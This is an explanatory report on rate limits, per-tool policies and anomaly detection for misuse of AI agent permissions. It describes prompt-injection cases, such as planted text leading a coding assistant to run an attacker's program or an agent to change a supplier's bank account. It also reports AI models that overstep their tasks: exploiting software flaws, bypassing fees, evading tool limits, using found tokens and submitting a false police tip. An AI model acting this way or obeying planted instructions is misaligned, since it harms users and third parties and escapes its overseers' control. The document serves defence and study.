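# Per-tool policies and learned anomaly detection for misuse of AI agent permissions

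## How AI agents use permissions and how those permissions are misused

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mail client, a file store or a payment service. The agent needs permissions to use these tools, such as an account, an access token, or the right to read a folder or move money. These permissions usually outlast the task they were granted for, and they allow harmful actions as well as sensible ones. Permission misuse is an action that the agent's credentials allow but the user's task does not justify.

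Three kinds of control aim to catch this misuse. A fixed rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given period, whatever the task. A per-tool policy specifies whether the agent may call a particular tool, with which arguments, in what order and how often. Learned anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with a statistical description of past behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Rate limits are by far the simplest to set up, so the other two are worth using only if they catch misuse that rate limits miss, without blocking too much legitimate work.

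### From a request to a tool call

A tool call is one request by the agent to a named tool, with arguments. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant that searches company filings, where the arguments are the search text and a limit on the number of results. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", describes how agents make these calls in a loop. The agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates its state with the result, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. A session is one full run of the agent, starting with the user's request. A trace is the record of a session's calls, arguments and results.

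Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, according to IntuitionLabs. The agent gets a list of available tools from a server, sends a call and receives a result, which is added to the model's input for its next step. A sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation contains the method (a tool call), the tool's name (a document search), the query, and some data about the protocol version and the client program, but has no field for the user's task.

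The Model Context Protocol used to keep sessions that linked one request to the next. Its *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed them, so a server that needs to connect several calls now passes an identifier as an ordinary argument. This matters for detecting misuse because a payment server that handles each request separately cannot connect a payment to yesterday's unless its operator keeps a log and links the entries.

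### What a valid credential leaves open

Authorization in MCP is optional, but where an operator uses it, the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf in another. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* explains that a separate authorization server deals with the user and issues the agent a short-lived token that works for only one server, so the agent never holds the user's password. These limits reduce the harm a stolen token can do, but they don't stop an agent from misusing a token it was legitimately issued.

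In *SoK*, another survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to an old habit of treating authorization as a substitute for trust. A conventional system checks a program's permissions once, at login, on the assumption that the program will then follow the logic its developers wrote. An agent has no such fixed logic. In their example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on what it has just read. The mail server receives a valid request in both cases.

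They also prove that no general method can determine in advance whether any given agent will ever violate a set of permissions. Suppose such a method existed. One could build an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and performs one forbidden deletion if and only if that program halts. Applying the method to this agent would reveal whether the program halts, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine that. The proof is sound, but it rules out only perfect prediction for every possible agent. An operator can still refuse the forbidden deletion when the agent attempts it. It is harder to handle actions that nobody wants to forbid outright, such as reading mail.

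For those, Shi and colleagues propose that permission should depend on trust at the moment of the call. In their formula the system divides trust by risk,

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \geq \theta,$$

where $T_B$ is trust in the information the agent has taken in, $T_I$ is trust in its current plan, $R_P$ is the damage the action could do, and $\theta$ is a safety margin. Above a high margin the call proceeds, below a low one the system blocks it, and in between the user decides. The formula puts the difficulty in the right place without removing it, because somebody still has to produce a number for trust in the agent's plan.

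### Four kinds of misuse

Misuse of a valid permission can begin in four ways, and they leave different evidence behind.

The best-known form of misuse is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content the agent reads steer it away from the user's task. Dehghantanha imagines a user who asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's description telling the AI to download and execute a program. The assistant, which has a tool for running commands, treats the line as part of its job and runs the attacker's program. A session is hijacked from the point where the agent begins to follow such instructions. The trace then contains two clues, the planted text and a call unrelated to the user's request.

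An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of such actions by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a token or fee required to access data, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web-fetching tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises one case in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. The tokens were genuine, so a check of credentials alone would have allowed every request.

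It is hard to say how often this happens. The one clear count comes from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. But this was a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent would do this in routine work such as filing expenses.

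A third kind of misuse starts when someone takes over another person's account. Dehghantanha gives the example of an attacker who gains control of an email account that an agent relies on and sends the agent instructions through what looks like a legitimate channel. An intruder logged in as the user can also give the agent a new task directly. The agent's tool calls then match the stated request, so comparing the two will not reveal the misuse. The request itself may still look unusual compared with the real user's habits.

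Runaway loops are the crudest kind of misuse. The agent repeats a call, or a cycle of calls, because its stopping condition is never met. Dehghantanha lists loops as one way an attacker can exhaust a quota or run up a bill ("Denial of Cash"), though an ordinary bug or a confusing error message can have the same effect. Each call may be harmless and even justified, but the number of calls can cause damage. Fixed limits work best against loops. Shaw's example policy includes one, which counts three identical calls within five minutes as a loop.

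### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The most awkward case in Anthropic's October report involved a single form submission. On July 18, 2026, the company was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." One of those pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model filled in the form with a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

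Anthropic had instructed the model not to buy things, log in or open an account, give out personal data, or send anything destructive. According to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The form was also open to the public, so submitting it required no credentials.

The police department did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted it in early October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic had noticed the incident only on September 28, ten weeks after it happened. The department called the delay "unacceptable."

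The task was so loose that it is arguable whether the model exceeded it. Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The company attributes most of the other incidents to "persistence", or working around an obstacle instead of stopping, but this one does not fit that pattern well. When choosing controls, the motive matters less than the number of calls. The harm came from a single call, and a rate limit that allows any form submissions would still allow the first one. Anthropic says it has since built tooling that blocked all the disclosed cases in testing. This is encouraging, but the tooling may still miss new incidents.

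### What is allowed and what is usual

A per-tool policy restricting form submissions would have stopped the tip to the police. An anomaly detector trained on thousands of earlier test runs, none of which involved writing to the police, might also have stopped it.

A policy defines what is allowed. In Shaw's example, the assistant may request at most 100 search results, and a call requesting more fails the first time it appears. It would still fail if every agent in the company made the same call daily. The weakness of a policy is that it covers only the situations its author anticipated.

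Anomaly detection compares new behaviour with a baseline, a description of normal behaviour drawn from past sessions. The detector gives each new call or session an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from the baseline, and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Nobody has to foresee the particular misuse. However, unusual behaviour is not necessarily misuse. An employee's first request to pay a foreign supplier, for example, is unusual but may be entirely proper. Misuse can also go undetected if it was already present in the past sessions, because it will look normal.

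Anomaly detection is much older than AI agents and comes from efforts to detect intruders in shared computers. In 1980 James Anderson, in a report for the US Air Force, proposed searching audit logs for users who behaved out of character, including people who misused access they legitimately had. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned this into a general design, with a statistical profile for each user and an alarm when activity strayed from it. One of the models Denning considered was a fixed limit, for instance on failed password attempts in a short period, so rate limits and learned detection were considered together from the start. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied the method to programs instead of people. They recorded the short sequences of system calls that a Unix program makes in normal operation and looked for sequences outside that record.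 An agent's trace of tool calls resembles those sequences, but it varies more because an agent does whatever its user asks, while a mail program does much the same thing every day.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a company examines 1,000 sessions, of which 20 contain misuse and 980 are legitimate. A detector flags 65 of the 1,000, and 16 of those contain misuse. In a separate trial of a defence that can block calls, the company stages 50 attacks and gives the agent 100 ordinary tasks. The table shows the usual measures, calculated from these invented counts.

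| Measure | What it is | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of misuse that the detector flags | 16 of 20 misuse sessions | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate sessions that the detector flags | 49 of 980 legitimate sessions | 5% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real misuse | 16 of 65 alarms | 25% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random misuse session scores above a random legitimate one | 18,228 of 19,600 pairs | 0.93 |
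| Attack success rate | Share of attacked sessions in which the attacker reaches the goal | 3 of 50 attacked sessions | 6% |
| Benign utility | Share of attack-free tasks the agent still completes with the defence in place | 72 of 100 tasks | 72% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, three alarms in four are false here because legitimate sessions far outnumber misuse sessions. Recall, false positive rate and precision all change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more misuse but also disturbs more honest users. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires no threshold because it compares every misuse session with every legitimate one, here 20 × 980 pairs. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, AUROC does not measure how a detector performs at the threshold its operator will use.

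The last two measures, attack success rate and benign utility, describe outcomes rather than alarms and need to be read together. A defence that refuses every call has a perfect attack success rate of zero, but its benign utility is also zero. Measuring how much utility a defence removes also requires the benign utility of the undefended agent. If the agent completed 80 of the 100 tasks without the defence and 72 with it, the defence reduced the total by eight.

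### An office assistant and three cases of misuse

A hypothetical office assistant serves as a common example for the different controls. It acts for one employee through that employee's account and can read mail, search and open files, send mail and pay invoices. All of these permissions are valid at all times.

In case A, the assistant reads 400 files in one minute. A planted instruction to gather documents could cause this, or the assistant could be stuck in a loop. The employee might also have asked for an index of an old archive, in which case the task requires all 400 reads.

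In case B, the assistant sends one email of ordinary size, with a confidential file attached, to an address outside the company. It might send an email that looks the same when the employee wants an outside lawyer to look at a draft contract.

In case C, the assistant makes a slightly inflated payment every day for a month, such as $1,020 on a $1,000 invoice. After thirty days, the company has lost $600. Each payment goes out at a normal hour and pace and for a nearly normal amount, and a late fee or a change in exchange rates could explain the difference on any single day.

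## Fixed rate limits

Web services used fixed rate limits long before AI agents existed. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, gives three reasons for them: protecting servers from floods of requests, controlling costs and sharing capacity fairly between users. These reasons do not include catching a customer who misuses a valid account, so an operator who puts a rate limit on an agent is using it partly for a new purpose. How well the limit works depends on how it counts, what it counts and whose calls it adds together.

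### Three ways to count calls

The simplest method is the fixed window. The limiter divides time into equal periods, such as minutes, and keeps one counter, which goes up by one with each call. Once the counter reaches the limit, N, the limiter refuses further calls until the next period starts and the counter resets to zero.

A fixed-window limit of N calls can let through up to 2N calls in a short span around the reset. Suppose the limit is 30 calls a minute, and an agent makes 30 calls at 12:00:59 and 30 more at 12:01:00. Neither minute contains more than 30 calls, so the limiter allows all 60 within about a second.

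A sliding window closes this gap by storing the time of every call it allows. When a new call arrives, the limiter deletes all times more than a minute old and allows the call if fewer than 30 remain. In the example, the 30 calls from 12:00:59 still count at 12:01:00, so the agent has to wait until 12:01:59.

The token bucket works differently. Each agent has a bucket that holds at most B tokens, and every call removes one. The bucket refills at a steady rate of r tokens per second. When a call arrives, the limiter first updates the number of tokens:

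$$\text{tokens} = \min(B,\ \text{tokens} + r \times \text{elapsed time})$$

A token bucket allows a call if enough tokens are left. With a capacity of B = 10 tokens and a refill rate of r = 0.5 tokens per second, an agent that has been idle for a while can make ten calls at once. The bucket is then empty, and four seconds later it holds two tokens. Because the bucket never holds more than B tokens, an agent can't save up a whole night's tokens for one burst in the morning. An agent can still exceed the refill rate for a short time. The bucket gains 30 tokens a minute, but an agent that starts with a full bucket can make 40 calls in the first minute.

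| Method, set to 30 calls a minute | What the limiter stores | Most calls in any 60 seconds | Memory per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One counter and the start of the period | 60 | 16 bytes |
| Sliding window | The time of each allowed call | 30 | 240 bytes |
| Token bucket with B = 10 | Tokens left and the time of the last refill | 40 | 16 bytes |

Guan estimates that each stored number takes eight bytes. For a service with a million users and a limit of 100 calls, the sliding window therefore needs 800 megabytes and the other two methods need 16. A company with a few hundred agents can ignore this difference, so it has little reason to accept the gap in the fixed window.

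*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, calls its rate limit "fixed-window", but its formula counts the calls in the interval just before each request, which makes it a sliding window.

### Whose calls, and calls or money

A rate limit can count calls per agent, user, tool or session, or per combination of these, and each choice leaves a different way around the limit. If each session has its own counter, a new session gets a new allowance. Counting per agent gives a user with five agents five allowances. Counting per user prevents both workarounds, but a runaway agent can then use up the allowance of the user's other agents. Separate counters for each tool let an operator allow many file reads and few payments. *OpenPort Protocol* counts calls by access key and network address together, so the same key used from two addresses gets two allowances. Per-session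 limits also need an identifier that links a session's calls, and the Model Context Protocol no longer supplies one.

The number of calls is often a poor measure of their effect. A payment call can move one dollar or a million. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential for agents that sets separate limits on calls and spending. Its example allows 60 calls a minute, $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a day. With only the first two limits, an agent could pay out $300,000 in a minute. The daily cap would stop it after five payments of the maximum size, but the system has to keep a running total to enforce that cap. Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 evaluates each call independently, so many small transfers could together exceed an aggregate limit. A draft of version 1.1 adds totals over a sliding window.

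*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, describes operators who confused step limits with spending limits and relied on a framework's step counter to control spending. The limits commonly cited for this purpose are 20 steps in LangGraph, five in CrewAI and four in AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. These counters limit how many times an agent goes round its loop, but they don't measure what each step costs, and one step with a very long input can cost more than several short ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, instead sets out four separate budgets for an agent, covering tool calls, text processed, time and the risk of a forbidden change. A counter can track the first three, but someone has to estimate the risk for the fourth.

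### Limits in current agent systems

AgentWall is a program that checks an AI agent's actions on a personal computer before they take effect. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested the program's rate limiter with a script that made 35 requests to run a command within 60 seconds, against a limit of 30 for that tool. The program allowed the first 30 and denied the last five, and a separate log recorded the same results. This confirms that the counter works, but it provides no evidence about misuse, because the test included neither an attack nor a legitimate task that needed 35 commands.

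*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the limiter in a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway checks whether the user's role permits the tool, then checks the arguments, and counts the call only if it passes both checks. Each tool has a fixed-window counter that everyone in the same workspace shares. An attacker can therefore still use up the workspace's allowance, but only with permitted calls.

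Cloud providers recommend similar limits. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* advises operators to limit each agent's request rate at both the gateway and the tool, and to cap concurrent calls. It presents these limits as protection against resource exhaustion and relies on authorization rules to determine whether an agent may use a tool.

The server also has to refuse requests in a form the agent can handle. Under *OpenPort Protocol*, the server returns a standard "too many requests" error, with a waiting time if possible, and the client must wait before retrying. An agent that retries immediately adds to the load the limit was meant to reduce. The specification also recommends that a retried write carry the same identifier as the original, so that a delayed retry cannot, for example, pay an invoice twice.

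### Rules for repeated calls

Some systems add a stricter rule for loops. Shaw's example policy has one alongside its general quota of three calls a minute. Such a rule takes effect at the third identical call, so it can stop a stuck agent long before the agent reaches a general limit of 30 or 60 calls.

RADAgent, an agent that processes genetic sequencing data, responds to a repeated call with an instruction to stop and summarise. According to *RADAgent* (2026), this instruction was issued 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent carried on until it reached the cap on total calls. The two controls work well together here because the cap ends the loops in which the model ignores the instruction.

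Many agent loops never call a tool. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that scans agents' source code for loops without a reliable exit. Manual review confirmed 68 of its findings, 47 of which involved unbounded retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In one project, the code keeps calling the model until the answer has the right format. A limiter that counts only tool calls would not count these calls, even though each one adds to the model bill.

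Repeated identical calls can be reasonable. *OverServe* (2026) describes an attack on an agent whose user asks it to synchronise a staff directory and confirm that the job has "fully finished". The agent checks progress with a status tool that takes no arguments and returns the correct status. Without interference, the task took five calls. When the attacker kept changing the directory so that the job never finished, the agent made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and reached its budget of 40 turns in every run. The budget limited the total to eight times the normal number of calls. A rule against identical calls could have stopped the agent sooner, but it would also stop an agent that checks a legitimate ten-minute job once a minute. The rule would not catch an agent that changes one argument each time.

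### An upper bound on harm

A limit offers a guarantee that no detector based on past behaviour can match. If an agent can make at most N calls in a period, and no single call can do more harm than $h_{\max}$, then

$$\text{harm in one period} \leq N \times h_{\max}.$$

With a limit of ten payments a day and a maximum of $5,000 each, the company can lose at most $50,000 a day, even to an attack that nobody has thought of. The limit requires no records of normal behaviour, so it applies from the first day. The limiter also contains no model that an attacker could manipulate, so it still stops the agent after ten payments if injected text leads the agent to treat a hundred as urgent.

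The guarantee holds only if every call passes through the counter. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools for commands, files and web access, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The counter also has to add up calls across all the agent's sessions, or the bound applies to each session separately. With a fixed window, the loss around midnight can be double the daily figure. The harm from any single call also needs a limit, because a cap of ten emails a day doesn't meaningfully limit the loss if one email can carry the entire customer database.

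Even a sound bound may be too loose to be useful. The operator has to set the limit N high enough for the busiest legitimate day, so on a quiet day the agent can do much more than its work requires.

### What a count cannot detect

A rate limit above zero allows any single damaging action, such as a false tip to the police. It also misses misuse slow enough to stay under the limit, and it blocks legitimate work that exceeds it.

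Network monitoring gives an idea of how bad the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms can be. *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (2026) tested a fixed threshold on traffic volume against automated scans that spaced out their requests. At 57,102 packets per second, a threshold calculated from earlier traffic, the simulated detector caught 2.53% of the scanning traffic. Lowering the threshold to 34,928 raised this to 90%, but the detector then also flagged 68.10% of normal traffic. The percentages don't carry over to AI agents, because these scans came from many machines and not from one agent with a valid account. But a fixed rate limit on an agent has the same weakness: if an attacker can keep the volume within the normal range, no single threshold separates misuse from normal use.

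A fixed limit that allows legitimate bursts is too loose the rest of the time. In the network logs examined in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), backup traffic at night ran at about 30 times its daytime level. A limit high enough for those backups would allow about 30 times the usual backup traffic during the day. Setting a different limit for each hour would help, but the operator would need to know what is normal at each hour, and the limit would no longer be a single preset number.

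A wrongly applied limit matters more when the work can't wait. Guan cites advice from the payments company Stripe that rate limits suit cases where users can slow down without changing the outcome. That is usually true of an agent indexing an archive, but not of one that has to warn 200 employees about a burst pipe.

### The three cases under fixed limits

Suppose the company gives its office assistant fixed-window limits of 30 file reads a minute, 20 emails an hour and 10 payments a day, and caps each payment at $5,000.

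In case A, the assistant tries to read 400 files in one minute. The limiter allows 30 and refuses 370, or allows 60 if the burst falls across a reset. The limit works better here than in the other two cases, but it only slows the assistant down. An assistant that keeps trying can read all 400 files in about 13 minutes, so the limit prevents most of the harm only if somebody responds to the refusals in that time. The employee who wanted an index of the archive waits the same 13 minutes, which is a minor delay. A cap of 100 reads per session would stop the misuse after 100 files, but it would also leave three-quarters of the employee's index unfinished.

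In case B, the assistant sends one email with a confidential file to an outside address. This raises the count from zero to one, well below the limit of 20, so the limiter allows it. Only a limit of zero would block this email, and it would also block all other mail. A rule about the recipient could distinguish this email from legitimate ones, but it would restrict the call's arguments rather than its rate.

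In case C, the assistant makes one payment of $1,020 a day on invoices for $1,000. It uses a tenth of its daily allowance, and each payment is far below the maximum, so neither limit stops it. A monthly spending cap would barely reduce the loss. Even if the company knew that the month's invoices came to exactly $30,000 and set the cap there, the first 29 payments would total $29,580 and go through. The limiter would block the thirtieth, but the company would already have lost $580 of a possible $600. The cap would also block payment of any legitimate extra invoice that took the month's total above $30,000.

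### Evidence on limits used alone

No published study appears to test a fixed rate limit by itself against different kinds of agent misuse and also measure how much legitimate work it blocks. This gap is odd because a fixed limit is the obvious baseline for every more complicated control. A useful study would run the same attacks and legitimate tasks through a fixed limit, a set of per-tool rules and a learned detector, and report recall and false positive rates for each.

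The closest test of a cap comes from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which describes the Omega platform. In one attack, a planted instruction tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, although the user asked for one. Attacks of this type, which make the agent repeat a legitimate action, succeeded in 90% of attempts without a policy and in none with a policy that allowed one purchase. This cap counted purchases within a task, not within a period, and the policy's author already knew that the right number was one. The policy also restricted which servers the agent could contact. The paper does not report how the agent performed on attack-free tasks with the policy switched on, so the effect on a customer who really wants two guitars is unknown.

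Kodathala's results provide even less evidence about rate limits. Two of the 11 incidents in that evaluation involved exhausting resources, one through an infinite loop and the other by filling up storage. Of the six models, one attempted the loop and none attempted to fill the storage. The gateway blocked that attempt, but it checks roles and arguments before applying the counter, so the result does not isolate the counter's effect.

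*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks while some of the content they read contains planted instructions. Trace length alone separated hijacked from benign runs with an AUROC of 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing, so the number of calls carries some information about hijacking, but not much. Part of that information may come from the choice of models, because one model produced 81.3% of the hijacked runs in the main test set and may make more or fewer calls than the others. The figure is also based on calls per session, not calls per minute, and hijacking is the only kind of misuse it covers. A simple count should work much better for runaway loops, where the number of calls is itself the problem.

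## Rules for each tool and its arguments

A per-tool policy, unlike a rate limit, can treat an email to a colleague differently from one to a stranger if someone has written a rule that distinguishes them. Much of the difficulty is in who writes that rule and how much they know about the task.

### What a rule contains

A rule names a tool, sets a condition on the call's arguments, on the state of the session or on both, and gives a verdict. The verdict is usually to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Shaw's system can also rewrite a call, for example by removing an access key from the arguments before the call goes out. A policy for the office assistant's send-mail tool could look like this:

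```
tool: send_mail
  deny   if the assistant has already sent 20 emails this hour
  deny   if an attachment is confidential
         and any recipient is neither a colleague nor on the approved list
  deny   if this session has opened a confidential file
         and any recipient is neither a colleague nor on the approved list
  ask    if any recipient is outside the company
  allow  if every recipient is a colleague
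  otherwise deny
```

The cap of 20 emails is an ordinary rate limit, now one of several rules. Checking the attachment rule requires only the call's arguments, while checking the rule about opened files requires a record of the session. The policy includes the rule about opened files because an agent can paste confidential text into an email without attaching anything.

The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things an operator can restrict to narrow an agent's permissions: the tools the agent can see, the use of tools the current step doesn't need, the arguments passed to a tool, the amount of data returned, and the authority a helper agent inherits. Many policies only list the permitted tools.

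*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested how well a list of allowed tools stops attacks. GPT-4o mini ran AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks with access only to the functions that each task's reference solution uses, which is about as good a list as anyone could write. seL4, a small operating-system kernel with formally verified code, refused every other call. Successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Completion of attack-free tasks fell from 68% to 58%, although with only 37 tasks this drop could be due to chance. In about half of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent paid the attacker using the payment function, which it needed to pay a bill. A rule that restricts the recipient can stop these attacks, which no list of tools can do.

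Some misuse consists of steps that are each acceptable alone. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) includes rules that can deny network access after a session has read sensitive data, even if the task permits both. The rules were correct in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which had several steps, and accuracy fell substantially without the rules about combinations and undeclared effects. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code does what the rules specify.

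Combinations can also span several agents. In a second experiment, Alhindi built an accounts team in which one agent read email, others checked and paid invoices, and a coordinator managed the list of payees. No single agent could read untrusted mail, see private data and also act. Yet a note hidden in a supplier's email reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple parser that passed on only a few fields, such as the invoice number and the total. With the parser, the note did not reach the coordinator in any of the 40 runs.

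### Default denial and the order of evaluation

The last line of the send-mail policy, "otherwise deny", blocks every call the policy's author did not foresee. For example, an email to a mailing list whose members the system can't look up matches neither the "ask" line nor the "allow" line, so the assistant can't send it.

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport denies unlisted tools by default but allows unusual arguments unless a rule forbids them. It first checks that the agent's credential is active and grants the requested capability, that a set of rules exists for that capability, and that the agent has a high enough verification level. It denies the call if any check fails. If they all pass, it goes through the rules, each of which describes a reason to refuse, and allows the call if none applies and no human approval is required.

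Two lines can match the same call. An email with a confidential attachment to an unapproved address matches both the "deny" line and the "ask" line. If the system stops at the first match and the "ask" line comes first, it asks instead of refusing. It is safer to apply the most restrictive matching verdict, because the order of the lines then makes no difference. Shaw's system evaluates every rule even after one has failed, so the log contains all the reasons for a refusal.

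### Rules written by developers

Developers can review a fixed policy before anyone uses the agent, and the same call in the same state always gets the same verdict. But they have to write the policy without knowing the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool, which an agent should use when the user wants to refund somebody but not when the user wants an inbox summary. A fixed policy has to permit the payment in both cases or in neither.

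Uchibeke reports a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, which allowed any recipient and had high limits, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under a restrictive policy, which granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, none of 879 did. This shows that an attacker who persuades the model still can't get past the rules. It doesn't show whether the rules are usable, because the restrictive policy effectively refused every transfer. Contestants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

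### Rules written by users

Letting users set the rules seems sensible because they know what they want better than developers do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget, or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

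One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
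| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-reviewed group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time either. The adjusted saving, including the time to write the rules, was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, since users write their rules only once.

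Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to decide while the agent was working, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, the user approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreach actions without blocking any required ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

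The study doesn't show why these users approved more. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, leaving more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, because that rate includes the actions blocked by "never". The categories were also very broad. Someone who wants the agent to book a taxi but not buy insurance can't express that with one rule about spending money. Nobody in the simulation risked losing real money or data.

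Categories written in plain language also require a program to decide which tools belong to each one. Yan built one with a language model and tested it separately. Under a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### Rules written by a model before the agent starts

A language model can write a separate policy for each task, based on the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes the policy before the agent opens any mail or web pages, so instructions planted in them can't influence it.

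Some tasks make that separation hard to keep. In *Progent* (2025), a model sets restrictions on arguments at the start, and after tool calls a model checks whether the results call for a change. An attacker has to manipulate both this check and the rewrite that follows to loosen the policy. But as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, the defence still relies on a model to ignore malicious instructions in those results.

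Sapien, a policy system from Google, fixes in advance how later information may affect the rules. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it can require the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then to pay only Acme and only the amount listed. The agent reads the amount later, but the check on the payment does not change. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, the policy first permits only fetching that page. Sapien then writes rules for the tasks it finds there. This is reasonable because the user has chosen to trust the page, but anyone who can edit the page can also shape the rules.

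Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for an allowlist of tools that a model had written for each task. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in which the attacks mostly misuse tools the task needs. Sapien ruled out 65% of the 212 attacks on that benchmark, and the allowlist ruled out 32%.

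With the policies in place, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Some failures had trivial causes, such as a rule that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury". Writing the policy took 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task, often longer than the task itself. Most of the remaining attacks relied on the content of a permitted message or file, which is hard to judge with a fixed rule.

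### One plan for each task

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured what each kind of rule adds. In the paper, GPT-5.2 writes one plan per task from the agent's system message, the user's request and the full list of tools, without access to anything the agent reads later. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the plan.

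The plan is a graph,

$$G = (V, E, \Lambda, \Pi, R),$$

where $V$ is the set of steps, $E$ records which steps must come before others, $\Lambda$ lists the tools permitted for each step, $\Pi$ gives the conditions on their arguments, and $R$ marks the steps that the agent may repeat. The model may restrict an argument only to values that follow from the request. If the user names a recipient, the plan can require that recipient, but if the agent has to look up the address, the plan leaves it open. In the default setting every step may repeat, so the audit puts no cap on the number of calls.

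When the agent makes a call, the code blocks it unless the tool appears in a step whose preceding steps are complete. It then tests the arguments and flags the call for review if they don't match. A further check for calls that would unlock administrative powers never stopped a malicious call, and another for text that also appeared in a recently refused call flagged only 1.7% of malicious calls. Writing the plan took 3.6 seconds, and a typical audit then took about six millionths of a second per call.

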